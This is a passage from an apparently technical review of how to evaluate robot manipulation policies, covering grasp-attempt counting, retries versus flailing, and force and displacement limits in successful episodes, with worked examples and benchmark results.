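Evaluators can count grasp attempts from signals that many robots and most simulators already record:

1. **Mark each closing and each contact.** Log when the gripper closes and when a finger touches the object. Force can stand in for touch. Peng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *FoRe*, register a grasp attempt when the grasp command is on and the measured force exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each dataset, high enough to exclude the sensor's fluctuations when the gripper carries nothing.
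2. **Merge brief gaps.** Treat two contacts as one attempt if the time between them is shorter than a stated gap.
3. **Test for a lift.** In simulation, check whether the object rises by a set height. Force can serve here too. When training a policy to retry after simulated grasp failures, Peng and colleagues counted a grasp as successful if the force stayed above its no-load level during the lift. *RoboHarness-RL* uses a simpler sign: the gripper closes on an object but doesn't close fully, so something must be between the jaws.
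4. **Label the outcome.** Useful labels are "closed on nothing", "touched but not lifted", "lifted and lost", "released on purpose" and "succeeded". The grasp command helps to separate the third and fourth. If the force disappears while the command is still on, the robot has lost the object. If the command has switched to release, it probably meant to let go.
5. **Number the attempts.** Start again at 1 for each object or step, and record the number on which that step succeeded.

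Someone should then compare a sample of the labels with video. Cowling checked the human scoring of all 1,340 episodes against the recordings and found 27 contradictions. The camera measure looked reliable in one respect, since it detected a gripped ball in 462 of the 463 successes and in none of the 282 episodes where the arm failed to start.

### How the choice of gap changes the count

Suppose a robot hand touches a can during these periods of an invented 20-second episode, and lifts it successfully in the last one:

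- 3.0 to 3.4 seconds
- 3.5 to 4.1 seconds
- 4.6 to 6.0 seconds
- 8.0 to 8.2 seconds
- 9.0 seconds to the end

The gaps between contacts last 0.1, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.8 seconds. The number of attempts depends on how long a gap must be to end one:

| Gap that ends an attempt | Attempts | Successful attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 s | 5 | Fifth |
| 0.3 s | 4 | Fourth |
| 0.6 s | 3 | Third |
| 1.0 s | 2 | Second |
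| 2.5 s | 1 | First |

The robot does the same thing in every row, but its behavior counts as a first-attempt success in the last row. A very short gap splits one grasp into several attempts whenever a finger shifts, while a very long gap merges attempts that any viewer would call separate.

In 0.3 seconds, the minimum gap Xu and colleagues chose between attempts, their policy issues three commands, each for a hand movement of at most 1 cm along each axis. That is enough time to adjust a grip, but not to back away far and approach from another side. A longer minimum gap can only merge attempts, so their student's first-attempt success rate would stay at 71% or rise. The overall success rate would not change. Reporting the first-attempt rate for two or three gaps would show how much it depends on this choice.

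### Where gripper signals overcount and undercount

Even with a sensible gap, counts based on gripper movements or finger contacts can differ from the number of failed attempts a viewer would count. The table shows the number of failures counted from each signal in some invented cases. The gripper column gives the number of times the gripper closes and then reopens, and the contact column gives the number of times the fingers lose contact with the object for at least 0.3 seconds.

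| What the robot does | Gripper | Contact | Viewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closes beside the can without touching it, then reopens | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Drops the can, then pushes it to the goal with closed jaws | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lets the can slip to the table with a finger still on it, then opens and grips again | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Opens very slightly for a moment without losing the can | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brushes the can on the way in, before closing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
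| Sets the can down on purpose to grip it from another side | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Holds a peg throughout and gets it into a hole on the third push | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each signal is wrong in at least one row. Combining both with the lift test and the grasp command would fix several of the errors. Identifying deliberate regrasps would still require a person or a more complex rule, because they produce signals much like those of a failed grasp followed by a release.

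Tasks with several objects are another source of overcounting. A robot that places each of five blocks on the first try still opens its gripper five times, so attempt numbering should restart for each object.

The last row needs a different rule because the robot can fail repeatedly during insertion or wiping without letting go. Counting gripper transitions would miss retries like those *CoTacWAM* reports. For a peg, an attempt could start when the tip touches the surface around the hole and end when the robot pulls the peg back a few millimetres.

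Another option is to count failures instead of attempts. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) defines recovery rate as the share of failure events from which the policy recovers. This works for any kind of task and includes failed episodes. However, evaluators still have to define a failure event, and an episode with six failures has six times the weight of an episode with one. The measure also can't replace the first-attempt success rate, because it doesn't show how many episodes had no failures.

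### How often evaluators publish counts

Published evaluations seem to report attempt counts rarely, though this is an impression from recent papers, not a systematic survey. *WISE* (2026), a paper on further training of VLAs, follows the more usual practice of measuring mainly whether the robot meets the full success criterion before the time limit. It uses 96 simulated episodes or 20 real trials per task and policy version. It states that "failed executions are not retried", which rules out rerunning a failed trial but not regrasping within one.

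Even studies of retrying don't always report results for each attempt separately. In their real-robot tests, Hao and colleagues allowed up to three attempts per episode and had a person judge whether the robot completed the task within that limit. A single rate for success within three attempts doesn't show how many episodes needed a second or third.

The data needed to count attempts is often already available. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) uses a simulator that logs whether the robot is grasping the object. According to this flag, π0 grasped a cube in 128 of 192 episodes, but it completed the task in only 32. The paper also uses the flag to mark when each grasp began and ended, and the same log could show how many times the robot lost the cube before each of those 32 successes.

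## When is a retry a skill, and when is it flailing?

There is a good case for giving a success full credit however many attempts it took. A robot can't know exactly how heavy or slippery an object is before touching it, so even a well-chosen grasp sometimes fails. People also miss and grasp again, usually without noticing. Recovering from a miss is useful because the job still gets done. On the insertion task in *CoTacWAM*, three of every eight successes would no longer count if retries got no credit.

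A failed attempt can also give the robot useful information. The system in *ShapeGrasp* (2026) estimates an object's full shape, tries a grasp, and uses data from the attempt to update its estimate before trying again. Second tries often work. In *GraRe* (2026), which describes a method for choosing among possible grasps, a robot cleared objects from cluttered scenes one at a time. In 25 cases, it made another attempt after a failure, and 21 of those attempts succeeded.

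In RoboARCade, Sharma and colleagues tell the AI models controlling the robot that "Fumbling is not failing" and let them retry as often as the step limit allows.

These arguments support giving credit to a robot that recovers from a mistake much more than to one that repeats the same motion until it happens to work.

### Four kinds of repeated attempt

A corrected second grasp changes something that plausibly caused the first to fail. In one *GraRe* sequence, the robot briefly lifted a brush, which then fell back. On the next attempt, the robot rotated the closing direction of its fingers by 80.7°, narrowed the planned grip from 69.4 to 53.3 mm, and removed the brush.

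A robot can also repeat the motion that just failed. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows simulated scenes in which a juice carton and a moka pot have fallen onto their sides. Although the policy had been trained on examples of recovery, it kept approaching them with grasps suited to upright objects. After several misses, its movements strayed further from the target, and it never found a grasp that fitted the fallen object.

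An accidental push may do no lasting harm. In a test by Hao and colleagues, the gripper pushed a can away instead of closing around it, but the robot picked the can up on the second attempt.

Finally, a robot can undo its own progress and then redo it. Another robot in *GraRe* lifted a starfruit and lost it twice, then removed it on the next attempt. Hao and colleagues saw a more persistent form of this problem when their robot reacted to drops in its estimated progress during an attempt, instead of reviewing the attempt afterwards. The robot could keep returning to positions it had already visited. Its average success rate across six test settings was 56.2%, compared with 74.9% when it waited until the end of each attempt and 54.0% when it had no retries.

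The four cases can overlap because they combine what the failed attempt did to the scene with whether the next attempt suits the scene as it now is. The brush case, for example, involved both lost progress and a corrected grasp. The table uses invented examples to show the two questions separately.

| Effect of the failed attempt | The next attempt responds | The next attempt doesn't respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
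| Nothing moved | Closes lower after closing above the cup | Closes above the cup again |
| The object moved but is still graspable | Reaches for the cup in its new place | Closes where the cup used to be |
| The robot lost progress | Grips the cup further from the rim after it slips | Grips it at the rim and drops it again |

Flailing is the right-hand column. A push or a drop isn't flailing by itself, though both can cost time or damage something.

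Liu and colleagues measured how well policies cope with the different effects of errors. They ran six policies on simulated tasks, collected 2,178 situations in which a run had gone wrong, and tested policies starting from those situations. A vision-language model sorted the situations into four levels, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels. The success rates below are unweighted averages over six policies and four groups of tasks.

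| Situation after the failure | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Little has changed, so a plain retry could work | 33% |
| The object has moved or turned but is still directly usable | 22% |
| The robot must first restore the object, for example by righting it | 14% |
| The robot must first deal with something else, such as a bowl in the way | 3% |

Success rates are low even in the first row, which covers situations where a plain retry could work. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, averaged 48% there, compared with 97% in ordinary episodes. Part of that gap is a selection effect, because every situation comes from a run that had already failed. But success rates are lower still in the later rows, which suggests that these policies cope worst when they need to do something else before the original task.

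### The chance of success on each attempt

One way to look for flailing is to ask whether later attempts work less often. Let aₙ be the chance that attempt n succeeds, given that all earlier attempts in the episode failed:

aₙ = episodes that first succeed on attempt n / episodes that make an nth attempt.

The simulated hand trained by Xu and colleagues provides an example. For the student version on new objects, a₁ is the first-attempt success rate, 71%. The overall success rate and the shares of successes on later attempts give the next two values:

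a₂ = 0.8806 × 0.106 / (1 − 0.710) = 0.0933 / 0.290 = 32%

a₃ = 0.8806 × 0.043 / (0.290 − 0.0933) = 0.0379 / 0.197 = 19%.

The drop in success after the first attempt does not necessarily mean that the robot is flailing, because the scenes that reach later attempts tend to be the hard ones. That alone could produce the same figures. If each attempt had a 92% chance of success in 72% of scenes and a 17.5% chance in the rest, the first three attempts would succeed 71%, 32% and 19% of the time, even though the robot never got worse at grasping.

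The values for the second and third attempts are also lower bounds, because some episodes ended without those attempts. How far off they are depends on when the 11.9% of episodes that never succeeded made their last attempt:

| When the unsuccessful episodes made their last attempt | a₂ | a₃ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third attempt or later | 32% | 19% |
| Second attempt | 32% | 49% |
| First attempt | 55% | 49% |

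The chance of success therefore did fall from the first attempt to the second, since a₂ can't exceed 55%. It could have risen from the second attempt to the third. The number of attempts in each failed episode would be enough to settle this.

The same policy does sometimes correct itself. Xu and colleagues show three sequences on a real robot in which the policy touches an object without securing it, adjusts its wrist position, fingers or direction of approach, and then lifts it. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the policy corrects itself.

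The student does this with almost no memory. Its input includes the current and previous positions of the hand and object and its last four actions, which cover 0.4 seconds. It can respond to where a failed grasp left the hand and object, but it has no record of a grasp it tried five seconds ago. This is enough if the failure visibly changes the scene. If the hand returns to the same place and nothing else has moved, a policy with such a short memory and no randomness will tend to do the same thing again.

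### What happens after different kinds of failure

Sorting failed attempts by cause shows more directly whether the next attempt responds to what went wrong. In RoboARCade, Sharma and colleagues do this for general-purpose AI models that control simulated arms. They divide failures into three kinds: the model misunderstands the scene (for instance, it chooses the wrong object), chooses a poor approach, or chooses a good approach but carries it out imprecisely. For example, if a beam must be within 0.6 mm of its target sideways, a placement outside this tolerance but within 25 mm and 6° is initially labelled a precision miss. A person or a vision-language model then checks the label.

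GPT-6 Astra completed 34% of subtasks on the first try, rising to 50% after five or more. Both percentages are shares of all subtasks, including ones it never reached, so they don't reliably measure the chance of success per attempt. The next table includes only actual retries and shows how they turned out for four models using the same visual interface: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic.

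| Previous failure and next result | Sol | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision miss, then success | 9% | 12% | 37% | 33% |
| Precision miss, then another precision miss | 66% | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| Precision miss, then wrong approach | 21% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Wrong approach, then success | 2% | 15% | 26% | 22% |
| Wrong approach, then precision miss | 10% | 25% | 31% | 25% |
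| Wrong approach, then wrong approach | 76% | 54% | 38% | 48% |

The remaining retries went to the wrong object.

After a wrong approach, Sol took a wrong approach again on 76% of its retries and succeeded on only 2%. This is probably the clearest published sign of flailing in a current model, especially since every model was instructed to say what had gone wrong before trying again. However, the "wrong approach" label doesn't distinguish repeating the same wrong approach from trying a new one that is also wrong, and trying several different bad ideas is more reasonable than repeating one.

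A precision miss after a wrong approach is a partial correction, because the model has found a workable method but not yet carried it out accurately. If these misses are counted along with successes, Fable corrected its approach on 57% of retries, Astra on 47% and Sol on 12%. After a precision miss, however, between 16% and 21% of retries switched to a wrong approach, so the models sometimes abandoned a method that needed only a small adjustment.

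Repeated precision misses are harder to interpret. If a peg lands 6 mm, 3 mm and then 1 mm from its hole, the robot is clearly adjusting after each miss, but the attempts get the same labels as three misses that all land 3 mm away on the same side. Sharma and colleagues report that successful corrections were small and measured, with the model noting, for example, that an opening was a few millimetres off the peg.

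Better information about the error also seems to help. Astra and Fable succeeded on 26% and 27% of retries after a precision miss when the interface gave them only colour and depth images. The visual interface, which lets the model position and inspect a virtual gripper before moving the real one, raised these figures to 33% and 37%.

### Loops and recoveries on a low-cost arm

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* has a failure category close to flailing called a "repetition loop", which is a repeated, oscillating or redundant series of actions that makes no meaningful progress. The study tested four policies on four tasks with a real arm, running 20 trials for each combination. Of the 181 failed trials, 171 (94%) contained a repetition loop.

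That figure shows that failing robots usually kept moving to little effect, but it doesn't show much more. According to the study, each failed trial is assigned one main cause, yet the counts overlap, and almost all the failed trials are labeled with both repetition and an unstable grasp. The categories also apply only to failures, so they leave out any robot that looped for 30 seconds and then succeeded.

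Its recovery figures do include successful trials:

| Policy | Successful trials out of 80 | Recoveries / opportunities | Recovery rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 45 | 8 / 26 | 31% |
| Wall-X | 41 | 8 / 39 | 21% |
| ACT | 27 | 2 / 31 | 6% |
| SmolVLA | 26 | 1 / 31 | 3% |

Recovery mattered most in a task where the robot had to pack several snacks into a box. π0.5 recovered six times and packed everything in 11 trials, while Wall-X recovered five times and packed everything in 6. If each recovery belongs to a different successful trial, 11 of their 17 successes came after a failure. ACT and SmolVLA had 33 opportunities to recover on this task and never did.

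The study counted only 127 opportunities but 181 failed trials, so it must have left out many failures, perhaps because they seemed impossible to recover from. A stricter or looser standard for leaving them out would change every rate in the table. The gap between the top two policies and the bottom two is probably large enough to remain, but the gap between π0.5 and Wall-X might disappear.

### When another try is worth making

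An attempt can be worth repeating without changes if it takes little time and effort and has a fair chance of working. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, studied this with another SO-101 arm. One policy put a cube in a tray and a second took it out again, so the arm could keep practising with little human help. Each attempt was a full run at either task and lasted up to about 48 seconds, after which the arm returned to its home position.

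The study compared two rules for when the arm should ask for help. Under the first, it kept trying as long as the cube was in the tray or the marked area of the table, and asked for help otherwise. Under the second, it also asked for help after two failures in a row.

| | Keep trying | Stop after two failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 (78.7%) | 21 of 32 (65.6%) |
| Robot time per success | 50 s | 57 s |
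| Joint movement per success | 7,690° | 8,326° |
| Human interventions per success | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Human time per success | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |

The first rule did better on every measure, but this is weak evidence against retry limits. It comes from three sessions with the first rule and two with the second, and chance could easily explain the difference in success rates (p = 0.21). The limit also caused little of the extra human time. Of the 10.4 seconds per success, people spent 7.1 retrieving cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach and only 0.8 answering avoidable calls for help.

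The limit may have helped little because the policy that placed the cube succeeded about as often after a failure as it did overall. It succeeded in 8 of 13 attempts made straight after a failed placement (62%), compared with 28 of 47 overall (60%). These are too few attempts to rule out a moderate drop after failures. But if a failure doesn't change the chance of success, stopping after two failures gives up an attempt that is as likely to succeed as any other.

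A steady chance of success on each attempt doesn't show that the robot was correcting itself, either. Neither policy learned anything between attempts, and a failed placement often left the cube in a new position beside the tray, so each retry may have been an independent try. The success rate across attempts can therefore stay flat even if the policy never responds to its mistakes, and it can fall without the policy getting worse.

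Telrandhe and Sharma also propose a rule that estimates whether another try is worthwhile. They haven't yet run it on the robot, but they applied it to the logs of these sessions. A success cost about 50 seconds of robot time, and a requested reset took 8.8 seconds of a person's time. If both kinds of time are equally valuable, help pays for itself only if

(chance after a reset − chance of a retry now) × 50 s > 8.8 s,

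which requires the reset to raise the chance of success by about 17 percentage points. At all ten points where the rule had to decide, the estimated benefit was negative, so it never asked for help. It would have made the same choices as the rule that kept trying.

The outcome might have been different in an earlier session, where the policy for emptying the tray failed twice in a row from the same state. Each time, the arm hovered 1 to 2 cm above the cube without going low enough to grasp it. It would have kept repeating this at 48 seconds per attempt because it had no other action to take. A rule that estimates success would need a few such failures to detect the problem, but someone watching could see after the second that nothing had changed.

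The written instructions in *Learning from Physical Experience* (2026) require a model controlling a robot to use what it saw in a failed attempt to change the next one. The model may give up if the task is clearly impossible to complete safely, or if several materially different attempts have failed in the same way and it has no safe idea left. It may not give up just because it missed one grasp or has already spent a lot of effort. This seems a better way to distinguish skill from flailing than a fixed number of attempts, because ten different tries can be sensible, while three identical ones may already be too many.

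### Tests that separate the cases

| Question | Test | Data needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do retries help at all? | Run the same scenes with retries switched on and off | Success and duration of every episode |
| Did the robot change its motion? | Compare the gripper's position and angle on successive attempts | Gripper and object poses each time the gripper closes |
| Did it respond to the failure, or just vary? | Compare plain retries, randomly varied retries and retries that use the failure | Success rates from the same failed states |
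| Did the attempt make the scene harder? | Start several new runs from before and after the attempt | Saved scene states and the results of each run |
| Did the robot undo its own progress? | Count how often a completed step becomes incomplete | A check of every step throughout the episode |

The first test is easy to run and can quickly reveal a useless retry. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), an AI model repeatedly rewrites the program that controls a simulated robot. After it added a grasp retry for a block-stacking task, episodes grew from 27–29 recorded frames to 32–39, but success didn't improve. The model traced this to the retry using the same 1.5 cm offset as the first attempt, which would reproduce the same miss. It then varied the offset between attempts. At first this also shifted where the robot put the block down, but after the model fixed that error, the program reached 83%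 success.

To compare two attempts, an evaluator needs the object's position as well as the gripper's. Suppose a failed grasp pushes a can 5 cm to the left, and the gripper's next position is also 5 cm further left. The robot has changed its motion relative to the table but repeated the same grasp relative to the can. That may be fine if the push was an accident, but not if the can moved because the fingers hit it at a bad angle. The evaluator also needs to know how much first attempts vary in the same scene, since a 5° change means little if the policy's grasps normally differ by 10°.

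A robot that changes its motion on a retry isn't necessarily responding to the failure. In the six settings mentioned earlier, Hao and colleagues found that plain retries had an average success rate of 68.3%. Adding random movements raised this to 72.0%, using the failure to adjust the policy raised it to 72.8%, and doing both raised it to 74.9%. The results varied by several points between repeats of the experiment, so random movements may have helped about as much as learning from the failure. An observer who called a different second grasp a correction would often have been seeing random movement.

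Running the task again from saved states can separate a hard scene from one that the robot has made harder. If the robot succeeds in 3 of 20 new runs from the original scene and 3 of 20 from the scene left by a failed attempt, the scene was hard to begin with. If it succeeds in 15 of 20 from the original scene but only 3 of 20 after the failed attempt, the attempt made the scene harder. Liu and colleagues tested a simulated robot stacking bowls by saving the scene every 20 control steps and running the task again from each point. The policy finished from the two states before its mistake, but from none of the later ones. They show only one rerun per state from a single episode, so the example demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how often retries make a scene harder.

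Evaluators could run the same test on a real robot, though it would be slower and less exact. A person would have to put the objects back by hand, perhaps by matching them to a photograph, and small placement errors could affect whether the next grasp works. Evaluators could limit the work by testing a random sample of failed attempts, including some from episodes that eventually succeeded.

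## What do contact, force and motion logs show about successful episodes?

An attempt count gives every attempt the same weight. A robot that crushes a paper cup on its first grasp and carries it to the plate gets a first-attempt success, while one that touches the cup lightly four times and lifts it on the fifth try gets a much worse count, even though it did no harm. To tell the damaging run from the harmless one, an evaluator needs to know what the robot touched, how hard it pressed and what moved as a result.

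### What each signal can establish

A simulator already computes all of these signals, so an evaluator only has to save them. A real arm supplies some of them itself, but others need extra sensors. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the sensors that could replace each of its simulator signals, and the table draws mainly on that list.

| In simulation | On a real robot | What it can establish |
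| --- | --- | --- |
| Gripper opening | Gripper width and motor current | Whether the gripper closed on nothing, is holding something or has lost it |
| Which bodies touch each other | Touch sensors, or inference from force and video | Which object the robot hit, and for how long |
| Force at each contact | Wrist force sensor, or an estimate from joint torque | How hard the robot pressed, after calibration |
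| Position and angle of every object | Outside cameras, markers or motion capture | Whether any object moved, tipped or fell |
| Joint positions and commands | Joint encoders and the command log | Speed, smoothness, pauses and the arm hitting itself |
| Rendered images | Camera video | Slips, drops and pushed objects, but not force |

Force measurements from simulation are hard to reproduce on a real robot. A wrist sensor measures the combined force on everything beyond the wrist, so it can't separate one contact from another. It also can't detect collisions between objects the robot isn't touching, such as a rolling cup hitting a glass. It misses most of the grip force too, because the two fingers push in opposite directions and their forces cancel at the wrist. Gripper motor current or touch sensors in the fingers measure grip force better.

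### One episode read three ways

In a hypothetical 30-second episode, a robot has to put a 70 mm wide paper cup on a plate. A spoon lies nearby. The robot's fingers have force sensors, and an external camera tracks the objects.

| Time | What happens | Gripper opening | Force on cup | Cup height | Spoon moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 s | Gripper closes beside the cup | 0 mm | 0 N | 0 mm | 0 mm |
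| 6.2 s | Gripper reopens, then closes on the cup | 69 mm | 4 N | 0 mm | 0 mm |
| 7.0 s | Arm lifts the cup | 69 mm | 4 N | 30 mm | 0 mm |
| 7.4 s | Cup slips out | 0 mm | 0 N | 0 mm | 0 mm |
| 9.5 s | Closed fingers push the cup into the spoon | 0 mm | 9 N | 0 mm | 60 mm |
| 12.0 s | Gripper reopens, then closes on the cup | 52 mm | 38 N | 0 mm | 60 mm |
| 15.0 s | Arm carries the cup over the plate | 52 mm | 38 N | 120 mm | 60 mm |
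| 18.0 s | Gripper opens with the cup on the plate | 80 mm | 0 N | 15 mm | 60 mm |

Judged by its final state, the episode is a success, since the cup is on the plate well within the limit.

Judged by attempts, it is a recovered success. The gripper closed three times, and only the third grasp held.

The contact record shows that the successful grasp crushed the cup, pressing with 38 N and squeezing it to 52 mm. The two failed grasps did no harm. In one the fingers touched nothing, and in the other they pressed with 4 N. A robot that had gone straight to the final grasp would have crushed the cup in the same way and scored a first-attempt success.

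### How often successful runs break a limit

SafeVLA-Bench analyzes finished simulated episodes in this way. It leaves the tasks and success checks of existing benchmarks unchanged and compares each episode with up to eight limits.

| What the software measures | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Force between the arm and furniture | 200 N |
| Force between the held object and furniture | 200 N |
| Largest force at any recorded contact | 200 N |
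| Movement of a bystander (an object other than the target) | 5 mm |
| Tilt of a held object while the robot carries it | 15° |
| Downward slip of a held object | 2 cm |
| Torque at any joint | 87 N·m |
| The arm touching itself | Never |

Fan and colleagues took the 200 N limit from a safety standard for robots that work near people. They apply only the limits that make sense for each task, so a robot may tilt a bottle to slide it into a wine rack, but they don't adjust the limits for each object. In the invented episode, the spoon moved much more than 5 mm, but the 38 N force on the crushed cup is far below 200 N and would pass the force limit.

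They call an episode unsafe if it breaks any limit that applies. A separate severity score measures how far the robot went past the limit:

severity = min(1, excess over the limit / (severe level − limit)).

For force, the severe level is 400 N. A 201 N contact therefore scores 0.005 and a 500 N impact scores 1, although each counts as one unsafe episode. Each episode gets the score of its worst violation, and an arm that touches itself scores 1.

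The study tested 18 policies on the four LIBERO task groups, with 800 episodes per policy. Fifteen succeeded in more than 90% of their episodes, yet 18% to 28% of their episodes broke a limit. The table shows some of the policies, and its last column gives the average severity over all episodes.

| Policy | Success rate | Episodes within all limits | Share of successes that broke a limit | Severity |
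| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.9% | 80.9% | 17.9% | 0.107 |
| VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.4% | 0.104 |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 77.6% | 22.2% | 0.147 |
| InternVLA-M1 | 96.4% | 81.5% | 17.4% | 0.118 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 72.0% | 25.5% | 0.169 |
| OpenVLA-7B | 69.4% | 77.4% | 15.6% | 0.174 |

Among the fifteen most successful policies, success rates differ by up to 5 percentage points, and the share of episodes that stay within all limits differs by up to 10. Chance could explain a gap of one or two points between policies, but not a gap of ten. For example, π0.5 and InternVLA-M1 have almost the same success rate, but π0.5 broke a limit in more of its successful episodes.

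The violations also differ by task group. Almost all of π0.5's unsafe successes on LIBERO-Spatial involved a displaced bystander, while on LIBERO-Goal about 70% of the violations were excessive force. Some of the displacements may be trivial, because the study's example record labels the plate that the bowl must land on as a bystander. If the full evaluation does the same, a placement that nudges the plate by 5 mm counts as unsafe.

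On RoboCasa-365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successes broke a limit. Across five policies that faced the same starting scenes, that share stayed between 45.5% and 47.5%, even though success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%. Some tasks may make violations hard to avoid. In one task, where the robot moves an item from a drawer to a counter, every success by every policy broke a limit.

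### How far to trust simulated forces

Fan and colleagues warn that their contact forces are partly artefacts of the physics engine, MuJoCo. It resolves contact once per simulation step, which smooths out brief, hard impacts, so the recorded peak may not match what a force sensor would have measured in the same collision.

Most of the force violations were brief. On LIBERO, the longest stretch above 200 N in an episode that broke the force limit typically lasted one control step, or 0.05 seconds. Counting only forces that stayed above the limit for at least two steps removed 64% of LIBERO's force violations. The fifteen most successful policies still broke some limit in 10% to 22% of episodes.

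The share of successes that break a limit depends on where the limits are set. On LIBERO, with a force limit of 200 N, 19.6% of successes broke a limit on average. Lowering the force limit to 100 N raised this to 37.2%, and raising it to 500 N lowered it to 10.5%. Comparisons between policies are more stable than these percentages, though the safest policy in every task group changed at 500 N.

Displacement and tilt are probably better evidence, because the software calculates them from object positions and they last longer. A bystander object that moved more than 5 mm typically stayed out of place for over 2 seconds.

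### The slips that the simulator missed

The slip limit seems the most relevant to retrying, but no LIBERO episode exceeded it, probably because of how slips are defined. A slip counts only if the object sinks 2 cm below its height before the lift while the gripper is touching it. A cup that falls back onto the same table returns to its original height, so the fall doesn't count. The lack of recorded violations therefore doesn't show that these policies never dropped anything.

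In a small test on a real SO-101 arm, the SmolVLA policy tried to put four kinds of packaged food and drink in a box, with ten episodes for each. A researcher watched the videos and marked any bystander object that visibly moved and any target that slid in the fingers or fell too early. The policy succeeded in 26 of 40 episodes, and in four of those successes the item slipped or dropped before the intended release but still ended up in the box. These four episodes don't necessarily include retries, because an item can rotate in the fingers without the robot losing it. The arm had no calibrated force sensing, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it pressed too hard.

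### Training on the safer of two successes

Fan and colleagues also used their limits to train π0.5. They ran it 1,600 times on LIBERO-Spatial, eight times from each starting scene. It completed the task in 1,577 runs, and 202 of those broke a limit, almost always by displacing a bystander object. They then paired safe successes with unsafe ones from the same starting scene, which gave 607 pairs.

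They trained the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs in which one example is better. Let L be the policy's average error in reproducing the actions of a recorded run, and L₀ the same error before this training. The training minimises

log(1 + exp{β[(L(safe) − L₀(safe)) − (L(unsafe) − L₀(unsafe))]}) + λL(safe),

with β = 200 and λ = 20. The first term falls as the policy becomes better at reproducing the safe run relative to the unsafe one. The second rewards it for imitating the safe run directly.

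The researchers tested each version on the same 200 episodes, whose starting scenes did not appear in training.

| Extra training | Success rate | Episodes within all limits | Successes that broke a limit, as a share of all episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.5% | 85.0% | 14.5% |
| Imitate randomly chosen successes | 99.0% | 84.0% | 15.5% |
| Imitate randomly chosen safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% | 14.0% |
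| Prefer the safer of two successes (average of three training runs) | 98.7% | 90.8% | 8.2% |

Training on imitation of safe episodes alone barely helped, but training the robot to prefer safe episodes over unsafe ones cut unsafe successes by more than 40% on average. Results varied a lot across the three training runs, which ended with 11, 16 and 22 unsafe successes, compared with 29 before training. One run also lowered the success rate to 97.0%.

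The improvement is narrow, since 24 of the 29 unsafe successes before training came from two tasks in which the bowl starts on or next to another object. The policy seems mainly to have learned to disturb that object less often. The labels don't include attempt counts, so the test doesn't show whether the policy learned to retry less.

### Progress lost and regained

Video can show lost progress even without force or position data. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, describe the method that *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* builds on. Their model's estimate of progress, Φ, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at completion, and three measures based on it are useful here:

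- **Path efficiency** is Φ_T × max(Φ_T − Φ₀, 0) / Σ|Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}|, where T is the last step. It equals 1 if progress rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling.
- **Regression** is the average gap between the highest progress so far and the current progress.
- **Stagnation** is the share of steps in which progress hardly changes.

Suppose the model gives the invented cup episode these progress estimates at nine evenly spaced moments: 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1. The net gain is 1 and the changes add up to 1.8, so path efficiency is 56%. Progress is below its earlier peak at three moments, by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so regression averages 11% over the nine moments. One of the eight steps shows no change, so stagnation is 12.5%. If the robot had crushed the cup on its first grasp and carried it straight to the plate, it would have scored 100% for efficiency and 0% for regression. Ji and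 colleagues acknowledge that runs with similar progress curves can differ in their contacts and collisions.

They applied these measures to Handover Mic, a simulated task in which a two-armed robot passes a microphone from one hand to the other. Each policy ran for 50 episodes.

| Policy | Episodes that reached full estimated progress | Path efficiency, successes only | Path efficiency, all episodes |
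| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion Policy | 44% | 94.9% | 66.0% |
| π0 | 98% | 88.4% | 88.1% |
| RDT, a policy for two-armed robots | 100% | 84.5% | 84.2% |

Diffusion Policy's successes also had the least regression, at 0.26%, compared with 0.96% for π0 and 2.55% for OpenVLA-OFT. But it was the least likely of the five policies tested to reach full progress. Ji and colleagues suggest that it works well until something goes wrong, and then rarely recovers.

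Any quality score that covers only successes can be lower for a policy that recovers from its mistakes. If two policies are identical except that one picks up what it drops, that one will have the lower average efficiency, because its successes include runs with drops, which count as failures for the other. Evaluators should therefore report such scores alongside the success rate.

The scores also depend on the model that estimates progress. Ji and colleagues tested how well several models could tell progress from regression, using 1,800 pairs of moments from the same run. Their chosen model, Robo-Dopamine, was right 83% of the time overall and 80% for the smallest changes, compared with 50% for guessing.

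That test provides little evidence about retries, though. The researchers removed stretches where the robot moved back and forth without advancing, and built the remaining pairs from demonstrations in which progress only rose. The "regression" pairs therefore appear to be ordinary progress shown in reverse. A cup falling from a gripper looks different from a lift played backwards, so the model may be better or worse at recognising real drops than reversed lifts.

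### When a smooth run is a stalled one

Many evaluations also measure smoothness, on the assumption that a capable robot doesn't move jerkily. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) calculates smoothness from differences between successive commands. If aₜ is the command at step t, the simplest measure is the average size of aₜ − aₜ₋₁. Acceleration uses aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂, and jerk uses the difference between successive values of that expression. Lower values mean smoother motion.

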